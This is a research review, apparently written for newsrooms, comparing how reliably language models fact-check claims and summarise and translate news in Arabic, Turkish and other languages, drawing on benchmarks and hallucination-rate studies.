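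*AraFacts*, by Sheikh Ali, Mansour and colleagues, gathered more than 6,000 claims that five Arabic fact-checking sites, including Fatabyyano and Misbar, had investigated since 2016. The sites use different ratings, so the researchers converted them to a common scale. They also kept links to the posts and pages that spread each claim, so a tester could give a model the original post instead of the fact-checker's version of it. This would remove the shortcut that TeViD exposed.

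| Source of Arabic material | What the model has to do | Real claims with verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| AraFacts | No set task; a collection for training and testing | Yes |
| CheckThat! 2021 | Decide which tweets are worth checking | Real tweets, no verdicts |
| CheckThat! 2026 | Judge claims with numbers or dates, using evidence | Yes |
| LC-Eval | Judge generated claims against a book | No |
| AraDynFact | Answer questions from memory | No |

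The 2021 CheckThat! data covers tweets in five languages, including Arabic and Turkish. Hasanain and Elsayed (2022), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning for Check-worthy Claim Identification over Twitter*, used it to train a small multilingual model, mBERT, on one language and test it on another. Training on Arabic tweets worked at least as well for Turkish as training on Turkish ones. No such transfer worked for Bulgarian or Spanish. The Arabic and Turkish tweets were both about politics and COVID-19, while the Bulgarian ones were only about COVID-19 and the Spanish ones only about politics, so shared subjects may have mattered more than similarities between the languages. Deciding whether a tweet deserves checking is much easier to transfer between languages than deciding whether it is true, which can depend on facts about one town.

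The 2026 round comes closest to a newsroom's problem. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer et al., 2026) describes a task with 3,260 Arabic claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim involves a quantity or a date and comes with evidence from the web. For each claim in the training data, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 20 different lines of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. Competitors train a program to rank such lines of reasoning and take the final verdict from the best ones. The score combines macro-F1 with how well the program picks out reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

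This is a sensible use of local data, since it rewards sound reasoning as well as the right label. But if none of the 20 attempts reaches the correct verdict, even a perfect ranking can't produce one. The competition's task of writing full fact-checking articles is only in English, and none of its 2026 tasks includes Turkish.

### Books, Wikipedia and missing dialects

*LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge claims against a very long document. GPT-4o summarised Arabic and English books, then wrote paragraphs containing up to five true or false claims about each. Human annotators compared the claims with the books. The models under test received the book and had to identify the true claims.

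GPT-4o judged 68.0% of single claims correctly in Arabic and 81.4% in English. When it judged a whole paragraph of claims at once, its accuracy was 64.2% in Arabic and 75.4% in English. The Arabic and English books were different, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o also wrote the claims, which Jubair and colleagues acknowledge could favour it.

The other seven models, ranging from a small Phi-3.5 to Qwen 2.5 72B and including the Arabic-adapted AceGPT-v2, all scored between 51.8% and 53.1% on single Arabic claims. In English, Qwen 2.5 14B almost matched GPT-4o. Models so different in size and training are unlikely to be equally good at judging Arabic claims. Probably either most of them gave nearly the same answer every time, or the scoring did not parse their Arabic answers correctly. The figures are therefore of little use for comparing these models, which all date from 2024.

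*LC-Eval* tests whether a model can check a claim against a long source, a skill newsrooms need. But its claims were generated from books by a language model, and a rumour about a ministry or a bombing is a different kind of text.

*AraDynFact* (Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues, September 2026) tests only models' factual recall. A large Qwen model extracted facts from Arabic Wikipedia articles about the Middle East and turned them into questions. Seventeen models were given 13,064 of these questions. The same Qwen model graded the answers and marked incomplete ones as wrong.

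The largest group consists of 4,619 medium-difficulty questions that ask why or how something happened. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered 42% of these correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 40%. Three smaller models built for Arabic scored lower, Command R7B Arabic (35%), Fanar 9B (34%) and ALLaM 7B (33%), but they did better than general models of similar size, such as Qwen3 8B (29%) and Llama 3.1 8B (21%). SILMA 9B, also built for Arabic, scored 26%.

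This result is a reason for a newsroom with hardware for a 7B or 9B model to try an Arabic one. It doesn't show that an Arabic model is better than a large general one, and the test leaves out the leading commercial models. A model that can recall an encyclopedia article may also still be unable to weigh evidence about something that happened yesterday.

Dialect is the largest gap in these studies. Arabic Wikipedia is in Modern Standard Arabic, and Iacobacci and colleagues leave dialects to future work. The books in *LC-Eval* are mostly formal and literary. The tweets in the 2021 task probably contain dialect, but the task doesn't require verdicts. So none of these results shows how often a model would misjudge a rumour in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Training on published fact-checks may not help much if the fact-checkers have rewritten the rumours in Modern Standard Arabic.

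### Small models against GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6

The most recent comparison between locally trained and general models comes from Factiverse, a company that sells locally trained models. Amatya and Setty tested the models behind its product in June 2026. Factiverse has published its test data and evaluation code but not its training data, so outsiders can rerun the test but can't check whether the test data resembles the training examples too closely.

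For verdicts, the models had to say whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or gives a mixed picture. The test has 300 pairs of claims and passages in each of 28 languages, divided equally among the three labels. For claim detection, they had to say whether a sentence is worth checking, in 114 languages. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Factiverse | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3 8B |
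|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, average of languages | 0.621 | 0.646 | 0.612 | 0.602 |
| Verdicts, English | 0.804 | 0.671 | 0.605 | 0.616 |
| Claim detection, average of languages | 0.728 | 0.679 | 0.749 | 0.474 |
| Claim detection, English | 0.905 | 0.618 | 0.689 | 0.365 |

On average, the differences between Factiverse's verdict model and the two large models are within the margin of error. In English, Factiverse's model is 13 points ahead of GPT-5.2. That advantage disappears outside English, where it should be largest if training on fact-checks made up for a model's weakness in a language. Amatya and Setty write that the model's performance drops less steeply than its rivals' in lower-resource languages. But they also report that its remaining weakness is concentrated in those languages, and that general models beat it by large margins in Amharic, Akan and Hindi.

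The most likely reason is that Factiverse, like other developers, has too few labelled examples in these languages. Fine-tuning helps in languages with enough examples, so a newsroom in Addis Ababa that buys a model "for 28 languages" may get one that learned its task mainly from examples in other languages.

The comparison partly favours the small model. Experts using the company's system produced the test labels and some of the small model's training labels, so it had been trained on examples of what the company means by "mixed", while the general models had only a short instruction. However, the general models relied partly on phrases in the evidence that indicated the verdict, such as "mostly true". When Amatya and Setty removed these phrases, the general models' accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. The small model had trained without such phrases, and its score hardly changed.

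The claim detection figures need more caution. GPT-5.2's English score is 0.62 in the comparison of costs but 0.85 in the discussion of errors, perhaps because the samples differ. General models also lost points for not answering yes or no. About 7% of GPT-5.2's answers and 11% of Claude's were replies such as "it depends", which the researchers had to convert.

These scores all measure verdicts on single passages, not how often the product's combined verdict on a claim is right. The comparison does show that a very small model could match the large models of early 2026 on a narrow task. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

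### Which sentences need a citation?

Independent support for small models comes from research on Wikipedia, where editors mark statements that need a source. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which sentences need a citation in 18 languages, including Turkish but not Arabic (*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*). They took sentences from the best articles in each language's Wikipedia and treated a sentence as needing a citation if it had one or if its paragraph ended with one. Whether a sentence needs a citation doesn't depend on whether it is true. A correct statement about London's economy needs one, while a plot detail from a film usually doesn't.

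With 5,000 native training sentences per language, the small models were clearly better on average. The older mBERT reached 71.3% accuracy and Llama 3 8B 70.7%, compared with 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 61.6% for GPT-5.2 with their best prompts. In Turkish, the best small model in the main comparison was barely ahead of GPT-5.2, at 72.9% to 72.2%, although Qwen3 8B reached 75.5% with a different fine-tuning method.

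These results are encouraging for local training, but the task suits it unusually well because each Wikipedia's editors have their own habits about what needs a source, and a model can learn these from examples. General models have been trained on the policy, but their output may not reflect how strictly Norwegian or Armenian editors apply it.

The study also shows that testing on translated sentences can overstate a model's accuracy. Quaremba and colleagues trained models only on English sentences and tested them in ten medium- and low-resource languages. Accuracy was as high as 87% on English sentences translated into those languages, but 15 to 20 points lower on sentences originally written in them. The translated sentences kept the subjects and editorial habits of English Wikipedia, so they resembled the training data. Factiverse's claim detection test also consists of translated English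 sentences, so its scores outside English may be too high for the same reason.

Even so, Llama 3 8B trained only on English examples beat the general models in almost every one of the ten languages. Adding 500 native examples raised its accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average and by nearly 8 in Uzbek. For a language with hardly any labelled data, starting with English examples and adding a few hundred native ones is a reasonable plan for this kind of task.

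### Would the advantage last on new claims?

A model trained to pick out sentences that deserve attention would probably work on new text, because the the features it relies on also appear in new sentences. Quaremba and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 100 sentences from randomly chosen articles in each of six languages, after correcting the labels by hand. Accuracy ranged from 7 points lower than on the best articles, in Azerbaijani, to 2 points higher, in Norwegian. A newsroom with a few thousand labelled examples has good reason to train a small model for this task, especially if it has to process hours of transcripts every day.

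Verdicts are different, because whether a new claim is true may depend on very recent events. A model that relies on wording will do well only as long as new claims are worded like the old ones. In the comparison by Shcharbakova, XLM-R far outperformed larger language models but lost about 10 points of macro-F1 on websites it hadn't trained on. TeViD's fine-tuned model hasn't been tested on other websites, since all its test claims come from Teyit, and its score of 0.729 would probably fall by at least as much there.

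A small model that compares a claim with evidence could be more reliable. Factiverse's approach is right in principle, but outside English the reasons to use it are cost and privacy more than accuracy. None of the Arabic studies compares a locally trained model with a leading general one on real Arabic claims, so an Arabic newsroom would be relying on results from other languages.

Turkish researchers could settle much of this with data they already have. They could train a model on Teyit's claims, then test it with and without evidence on recent Doğrula claims, worded as in the original posts. If the two scores were as close as in TeViD, the model would still be classifying claims by their wording rather than the evidence.

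## How often summaries contain unsupported statements in Arabic, Turkish and other languages

Checking a summary is simpler than checking a rumour in one respect, because the source document is already available. Few researchers have paid people to compare summaries with their sources in languages other than English. Some have instead planted errors in good summaries and tested whether models detect them, which doesn't measure how often the models' own summaries contain unsupported statements. A model that detects 75% of planted errors might add something unsupported to 10% of its own summaries, or to far more or fewer.

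### Twelve models summarise Arabic news

Alansari and Luqman (2025) measured an error rate by hand in *AraHalluEval*. They drew 100 articles at random from the Arabic part of XL-Sum, a collection of BBC news stories with professionally written summaries, and had twelve models summarise each in one sentence. Four of the models were built for Arabic (ALLaM, Fanar, Jais and Noon) and four were general multilingual models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and BLOOM). These eight have between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters, and the other four (GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ) are larger. The researchers call the larger four reasoning models, although GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers.

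Two native Arabic speakers independently compared each summary with its article, and a third settled disagreements. They looked for five types of error in the content:

- a wrong name
- a wrong value, such as a date or an amount
- a fabrication, meaning content that the article doesn't contain
- a wrong inference from what the article does contain
- a grammatical mistake serious enough to mislead

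They also marked summaries that ignored the instruction, departed from the article's content or switched into another language. Alansari and Luqman call the first five types factual errors and the other three faithfulness errors. Because the annotators judged everything against the article, nearly all of these are faithfulness errors in the usual sense. The two groups overlap, since a fabricated detail also makes a summary depart from the article, so it can count twice.

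A long summary has more opportunities for error than a short one. To allow for this, the researchers calculated hallucination density, which is the number of errors divided by the number of factual units, or separate facts, in the summary. A summary with one wrong fact out of four has a density of 0.25. One with two wrong facts out of ten has a density of only 0.20, although it contains twice as many errors. These are the averages for each model:

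| Model | Group | Content errors per summary | Density | Summaries that depart from the article | Annotators' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Larger | 0.10 | 0.021 | 10% | 5 |
| o3 | Larger | 0.16 | 0.032 | 12% | 5 |
| ALLaM 7B | Arabic | 0.21 | 0.066 | 20% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Larger | 0.20 | 0.075 | 17% | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Multilingual | 0.39 | 0.128 | 37% | 4 |
| QwQ 32B | Larger | 0.42 | 0.147 | 39% | 4 |
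| Llama 3 8B | Multilingual | 0.48 | 0.212 | 37% | 3 |
| Noon 7B | Arabic | 0.83 | 0.277 | 58% | 4 |
| Jais 6.7B | Arabic | 0.62 | 0.344 | 42% | 3 |
| Gemma 8B | Multilingual | 1.00 | 0.410 | 61% | 3 |
| Fanar 9B | Arabic | 1.22 | 0.486 | 75% | 3 |
| BLOOM 7B | Multilingual | 0.78 | 0.545 | 59% | 1 |

The models' ranking depends on the measure used. BLOOM made fewer errors per summary than Gemma but had a higher error density, so its summaries must have contained fewer facts. The annotators gave BLOOM the lowest rating, which suggests that density is closer to a reader's impression than the number of errors is. The share of summaries that depart from the article is more useful to an editor who wants to know how many need correction. That share was 10% for GPT-4o and 75% for Fanar.

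The better models also made different mistakes. BLOOM, Fanar and Gemma fabricated content in more than 40% of their summaries. GPT-4o and ALLaM each did so in only 1%, and more than half of their content errors were wrong inferences. An editor can catch an invented name by searching the article for it. A wrong inference is harder to catch because it may use only names and numbers from the article, as when "no cuts before October" becomes "cuts will begin in October".

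### How far ALLaM's advantage goes

ALLaM did better than every multilingual model of about its size. Its density was roughly half that of Qwen 2.5, the best of them, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Alansari and Luqman attribute the result to ALLaM's training in Arabic. They also write that its average error score was the lowest, but GPT-4o and o3 both have lower scores in the same table. ALLaM also did better than DeepSeek-R1, but with 100 articles the difference is too small to be strong evidence that it is more reliable.

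The result doesn't extend to Arabic models in general. The average density was 0.29 for the four Arabic models and 0.32 for the four multilingual ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without ALLaM, the Arabic average rises to 0.37, which is worse than the multilingual average. Fanar's developers further trained an earlier Gemma model on a trillion tokens of Arabic and English, yet Fanar made more errors than the Gemma model in this test. A newsroom therefore has reason to try ALLaM, but not to assume that every model built for Arabic will keep to the source.

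ALLaM's strength also seems limited to working from a document. In a separate test, Alansari and Luqman put 737 questions about common misconceptions to ALLaM and the four larger models, in Arabic and English. In Arabic, ALLaM did worst of the five, answering 66.6% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. All five models made more mistakes in Arabic than in English, by 2 to 10 percentage points. These are errors of factuality, since the models had no source to follow. The researchers didn't collect English summaries, so their study can't show whether the models also summarise less faithfully in Arabic.

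Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, tested six models' summaries of 100 Arabic articles, using five LLMs rather than people as judges. On average, the judges rated 1.2% of ALLaM's summaries inaccurate, compared with 5.4% for Qwen2 72B, 6.8% for Jais 70B, 9.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, 10.2% for Claude 3.5 and 10.6% for GPT-4o. In a comparison of five of the models, ALLaM's summaries also preserved the most claims from the articles, so its low rate wasn't the result of leaving more out.

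This supports the finding that ALLaM summarises faithfully, but the poor result for GPT-4o is doubtful. Jais marked 30% of GPT-4o's summaries as inaccurate and Llama marked 19%, while ALLaM, Claude and GPT-4o itself marked between 0% and 3%. With only Claude and GPT-4o as judges, GPT-4o's error rate would have been 0.5% and ALLaM's zero.

The judges' results differed just as much on whether shorter summaries are more accurate. Alotaibi and colleagues report that limiting summaries to 50 words cut the average inaccuracy rate from 7.2% to 5.0%. Among the five judges tested both ways, the rate based on Llama's judgements fell from 13.4% to 2.2%, while the combined average for the other four didn't change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that shorter summaries contain fewer errors, though they may well do so.

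Alansari and Luqman (2026) later tested 17 models in *HalluScore*, but on 827 Arabic questions rather than on summaries. Their hand-checked results for summaries therefore still come from 2025 models.

### Planted errors in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers Arabic and Turkish, but it measures how well models identify planted errors, not how often they make errors of their own.

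The source texts were English summaries of conversations and English answers to questions. Google Translate turned these into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and native speakers removed bad translations. GPT-4o then inserted one error into each text. Two native speakers per language checked that the error was there and labelled its type. This left 1,153 summaries, about 300 in each language except Hindi, which had 261.

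The errors fall into three types. In the original sentence "The utility plans no cuts before October", an entity error might replace the utility with the ministry, and a relation error might change "before" to "after". A sentence-level error adds a statement with no basis in the original, such as "It has also asked residents to stop washing their cars."

Each model saw the original text next to the altered one and had to name the type of error. GPT-4o did best. The table gives the percentage of planted errors in summaries that it classified correctly:

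| Language | Entity | Relation | Sentence-level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.1 | 79.0 | 67.6 | 80.2 |
| Arabic | 87.2 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| Turkish | 86.3 | 74.6 | 62.1 | 75.1 |
| Hindi | 82.0 | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.6 |

The order of the languages by score was the same for all 14 models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (76.8% in English and 71.2% in Turkish) to Mistral 7B (56.1% and 50.2%). The gap of about 5 points between English and Turkish is small for samples of 300, but it is more credible because it was consistent across models. GPT-4o probably had an advantage because it had written the errors. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

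The task is much easier than checking a real summary, because the models were told that every text contained an error and could compare it with a correct version, which a newsroom doesn't have. The scores also don't show how often a model would wrongly flag a correct text, since the test included none. GPT-4o's score of 75.1% in Turkish measures how well it identified errors in this test, not how often its own Turkish summaries contain them.

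Other recent work on Turkish also does not report an error rate. In *Turk-LettuceDetect*, Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues (2025) trained programs to find unsupported words in Turkish text, using machine translations of English answers and summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models made the errors in that data while writing English. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) tests Turkish summaries but scores them by how many words they share with a reference summary, so a summary can score well and still give the wrong date.

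### mFACT, an earlier attempt to measure and reduce the errors

In 2023, researchers had programs for scoring the faithfulness of English summaries but almost nothing for other languages. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) introduced mFACT, which extends the English scores to Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

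The researchers first ran four English programs on pairs of news articles and summaries. Two checked for distortions of the article, and two for names and other details that the article didn't contain. The researchers put the four scores on a common scale and averaged them. They took the pairs with the highest and lowest averages as examples of faithful and unfaithful summaries, and translated them into each language. They then trained a small multilingual model on the translations to tell the two kinds apart. Given a new Turkish article and summary, the model returns a score between 0 (unfaithful) and 1 (faithful), without translation into English.

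The mFACT scores sorted about 95% of translated examples correctly, but correlated only moderately (0.45) with people's judgements of real summaries. They are also not error rates, so a score of 0.35 does not mean that 65% of the statements are unsupported.

Qiu and colleagues also used faithfulness scores to train a better summariser. Models learn to summarise from example summaries, some of which contain details that are not in the article. Discarding all such examples would leave less to learn from, so the researchers kept them but reduced their influence. Training adjusts the model to bring its output closer to each example. The researchers multiplied each adjustment by the example's faithfulness score, so an example that scores 0.9 has nine times the influence of an otherwise similar one that scores 0.1.

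The improvement was modest and uneven. The average mFACT score over the six languages rose from 33.1 to 34.3 out of 100. It rose from 33.2 to 34.9 in Turkish and from 39.6 to 43.2 in Chinese, barely changed in Hindi, and fell from 38.7 to 36.8 in French. Native speakers who compared summaries of nine articles per language preferred the weighted model's in all six languages, including French, though they often disagreed with one another. The weighted model also copied less from the articles, so copying doesn't explain the improvement.

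Another of their experiments showed that training a summariser in one language can make its summaries in another less faithful. They trained a summariser on 1,000 English examples, either with no earlier training in summarisation or after training it on summaries in another language. The second version's summaries were closer to the reference summaries, but 41% of the names and other entities in them didn't appear in the article, compared with 17% for the first version. Present-day models learn from far more data and in different ways, so these figures are out of date. The experiment still shows that a summary can look more professional while becoming less faithful.

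### Do errors increase as resources fall?

Qiu and colleagues found that three small language models from 2023 produced more unsupported statements in languages that made up less of their training text. Vicuna 7B, for example, had an mFACT score of 57.3 in English, 23.0 in French and 13.5 in Hindi. But each language had its own separately trained scorer, so differences between the scorers could explain part of the gap.

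Stronger support for the idea comes from Thoresen and Smart, who gave five openly available models passages from Wikipedia and questions about them in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. For each language, they trained a detector on correct answers and on answers in which GPT-5-mini had inserted errors. The detector then marked every token in the models' answers as supported or unsupported. This is the share of answers with at least one unsupported token, according to the detector:

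| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The rates rise from English to Icelandic with every model. The share of unsupported tokens follows the same pattern, so longer answers don't explain the rise. For Qwen3 14B, that share was 1% in English, 3% in German, 8% in Danish and 17% in Icelandic. The detectors for German and Danish were about equally accurate when tested on planted errors, so the difference between those two languages is probably real. Thoresen and Smart publish no such test for Icelandic, and they warn that detectors may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, so the true rate for Icelandic could be well below 26%.

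Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) studied 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* and reached a different conclusion. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles, eleven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered them from memory, and a detector compared each answer with the relevant article.

The models wrote longer answers in languages with more resources, and these contained more unsupported tokens in total. But the percentage of tokens that were unsupported didn't correlate with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, which had only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Arabic had the second-lowest rate, and Turkish was twelfth, just ahead of Spanish.

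These rates are estimates that correct for the detector's mistakes. The researchers multiply the number of flagged tokens by the detector's precision, to remove false alarms, and divide by its recall, to add the errors it missed. If a detector with 60% precision and 75% recall flags 100 out of 1,000 tokens, the corrected number is 100 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, or 8% of the tokens.

This correction can be biased because precision depends on how common errors are. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used GPT-4 to insert errors into answers and measured precision on those answers. Suppose a detector catches 75% of bad tokens and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 30% of tokens are bad, its precision is 87%. If only 8% are bad, its precision falls to 57%, because there are more good tokens to flag by mistake. Correcting the second text's results with the first precision would give an estimated error rate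 of 12% instead of 8%. If this bias varies by language, it could hide a real relationship between error rates and language resources or create a false one.

People had labelled test answers in only five of the languages, including Arabic and Turkish. Using those labels, the estimated rate for Qwen 2.5 7B was 4.5% in Arabic and 7.8% in Turkish, and for Llama 3 8B it was 5.6% in Arabic and 13.2% in Turkish. The estimates varied so much between runs that the difference between the two languages is uncertain. Both models had lower rates in Arabic than in German, although they were trained on far more German text.

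The two studies conflict less than they may seem to. English had the lowest error rates in the smaller study but isn't one of the 30 languages in the larger one. A gap between English and the other languages could exist even if error rates among those other languages followed no order. The tasks also differed, since one study gave the model the passage and the other relied on the model's memory. It is too simple to say that errors rise steadily as resources fall, but the larger study doesn't show that a model is as reliable in Pashto as in English.

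Model size had a more consistent effect. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters reduced Qwen3's rate in Icelandic from 60% to 26%. In the 30-language study, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generally made fewer errors than smaller ones. Obaid Ul Islam and colleagues also found higher rates in models that officially support more languages, but this comparison rests on only five model families, which differ in many other ways, so it is a poor reason to avoid a multilingual model.

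### From answers to summaries

Thoresen and Smart's test is closer to summarising because the model is given a source. But each correct answer appears word for word in the passage, so the model can copy it. A summariser has to choose what matters and put it in new words, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. The ranking of languages may also apply to summaries, but the percentages don't.

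The 30-language study is less informative about summaries, because a model trained on little text about a Turkish dam may invent an answer without a source text and still summarise a bulletin about the dam correctly. The effect of length does apply to summaries. If a newsroom asks for 200 words in one language and 50 in another, each longer summary will probably contain more errors, even if the model has the same error rate per word in both languages.

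*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap in faithfulness between summaries in English and in nine other languages. An LLM judge scored summaries of text from screenshots, in English and in professional translations into the other languages. On a ten-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 9.67 in English and 9.63 in the other languages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.73 and 9.66. The paper doesn't conclude that quality was equal. The judge gave nearly everything close to full marks, including in English, so it may have been unable to detect a difference.

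### Published rates side by side

These are some of the error rates from the studies above. The dates are when the studies were published, and several of the models are a year or more older.

| Study and date | Task | Language | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman, 2025 | One-sentence news summary | Arabic | GPT-4o | Errors per factual unit, marked by people | 0.021 |
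| Alansari and Luqman, 2025 | One-sentence news summary | Arabic | ALLaM 7B | Errors per factual unit, marked by people | 0.066 |
| Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026 | Summary of any length | Arabic | GPT-4o | Summaries called inaccurate, average of five LLM judges | 10.6% |
| Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026 | Summary of any length | Arabic | ALLaM | Summaries called inaccurate, average of five LLM judges | 1.2% |
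| *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization*, 2026 | Summary | Bangla | A small model trained for summarising | Summaries flagged by GPT-5.2 | 0% |
| The same study | The same summaries | Bangla | The same model | Summaries flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% |
| Thoresen and Smart, 2026 | Question about a passage | Icelandic | Qwen3 14B | Answers with at least one token flagged by a detector | 26% |
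| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, 2025 | Question answered from memory | Turkish | Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsupported tokens, estimated from a detector | 7.8% |

The rows of this table can't be meaningfully ranked by the last column. In the first two rows, GPT-4o is about three times as faithful as ALLaM in Arabic, but in the next two, ALLaM is about nine times as accurate as GPT-4o. The Bangla rows describe the same 1,000 summaries, and the rate differs between 0% and 25.5% only because the judge changed.

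The figures also use different units. If a summary contains three facts and each independently has a 6.6% chance of being wrong, about 18% of summaries will contain an error. This is close to the 20% of ALLaM's summaries that departed from the article, and far from the 1.2% that LLM judges called inaccurate. The 7.8% for Turkish is a share of tokens, so the share of answers with an error could be several times higher. The *Halluverse-M3* results don't belong in the table, because they are detection scores.

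Comparisons within one study are safer when the models summarised the same articles and the same people or programs judged them, but they still apply only to the models tested. None of the rates comes from a leading model of late 2026, and the only Turkish rate is for answers from memory, not summaries. A Turkish newsroom will have to check a current model's summaries itself to find out how often the model adds something that isn't in the source.

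## How meaning changes when a summary is translated

A summary can be faithful to a Turkish article and still mislead an editor who reads it in English. Translation may drop a "not", turn an allegation into a fact or credit a quotation to the wrong person. These mistakes add to any made in summarising, and how they accumulate depends partly on whether the newsroom summarises or translates first.

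### Three routes to a summary in another language

Suppose a newsroom wants a two-sentence English summary of a 900-word Turkish article about a mayor.

A system can summarise an article first and then translate the summary. For example, a model summarises a Turkish article in two Turkish sentences, and a translation program turns them into English. The translation is short, and a Turkish speaker can check the Turkish summary against the article. But the translation program receives only the summary. If the summary leaves out the context showing that *başkan* means the mayor, the program may write "the president".

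It can also translate the whole article and then summarise the English version. This gives the translation program the context and lets an editor who reads only English compare the summary with a full text. However, the program has to translate 900 words instead of 40, which creates more chances for mistakes, and the summarising model treats every mistake as part of its source. An accurate summary of the English version can therefore be wrong about the Turkish article.

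Finally, a model can read the Turkish article and write the English summary directly. It can use the whole article when choosing each English word, but it leaves no intermediate text, so a checker has to read both languages. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, describe a failure of this kind in banking. A customer writes in Hindi that a payment has left their account but hasn't arrived. The English summary for support staff sometimes says only that the transaction failed, which suggests the money never left.

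Asking for English can also make a model's explanations less dependable. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, decide whether one Hindi sentence followed from another, quote the words it relied on and explain its answer. Hiding the quoted words changed its answer in 72% of cases when it explained in Hindi but only 46% when it explained in English, although its accuracy was almost the same. An editor who reads an English justification of a verdict on a Hindi claim may therefore get a less faithful account of how the model reached that verdict.

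### How two small error rates combine

If 95% of summary sentences are faithful and translation preserves the meaning of 94%, then about 89% are both faithful and correctly translated (0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893). This assumes that errors in the two steps are independent.

Summarisation and translation errors are often related. A long sentence with three names and a double negative is hard to summarise and hard to translate, so both steps may get it wrong. If all the unfaithful sentences were also mistranslated, 94% of sentences would come through both steps correctly, compared with 89% if none were. Assuming that the errors are independent therefore gives a result close to the worst case at these rates.

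A more serious problem is that the 94% may not apply to summaries. Summary sentences are dense with names, figures and attributions, and they lack the surrounding text that helps a translator. The multiplication also works poorly when the newsroom translates the article before summarising it, because one mistranslated name can then appear in every sentence of the summary, while a mistake in a paragraph that the summary leaves out does no harm.

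If 89.3% of sentences are error-free after translation and errors fall at random, about 71% of three-sentence summaries have no errors, compared with 86% before translation. People who rate whole summaries may not notice the difference. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared human ratings with sentence-by-sentence judgements from five language models. The human ratings followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful.

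The measured share of translations that keep their meaning varies with the translation program and with who checks the translations. Banerjee and colleagues used NLLB-200, an open translation model from 2022, to translate short English texts into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Hindi. Two bilingual people per language checked 50 examples, and between 86% and 92% of the translations kept their meaning. If 95% of a summary's sentences were faithful to the source, these rates would leave 82% to 87% both faithful and correctly translated.

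In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check summaries that Google had translated from English. It found problems in 5 of the 200 Turkish summaries and 4 of the 200 Arabic ones. But the researchers told the model that each translation was "likely already good" and that it should avoid overcorrection, so these rates are probably too low.

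### Changes that matter in news

An error rate counts all changes alike, but a newsroom can tolerate a clumsy adjective far more easily than a missing "not". The football example below is a real mistake from the study by Ryu and colleagues. The sentences about Ahmet and the water supply come from *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026), but the original water sentence leaves the verb blank for people to fill in. The other examples are invented.

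| What changes | Original | Summary after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Arabic: *lam yastabʿid al-wazīr istiqālatah*, "the minister did not rule out resigning" | "The minister ruled out resigning" |
| Who said it | Turkish: *yan binadaki teyzenin dediğine göre sular kesilmiş*, "according to the lady next door, the water has been cut off" | "The water has been cut off" |
| How certain it is | Turkish: *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, "Ahmet apparently saw Ali" or "reportedly saw Ali" | "Ahmet saw Ali" |
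| A number | Turkish: *yüzde 20'ye düştü*, "it fell to 20%" | "It fell by 20%" |
| A date | Arabic: *tishrīn al-thānī*, "November" | "October", which is *tishrīn al-awwal* |
| A name | English: "Scottish Cup semi finals" | Turkish: *Şampiyonlar Kupası yarı finalinde*, "in the Champions Cup semi-final" |
| A politically loaded term | Turkish: *beş terörist etkisiz hale getirildi*, "five terrorists were neutralised" | "Five militants were killed" |

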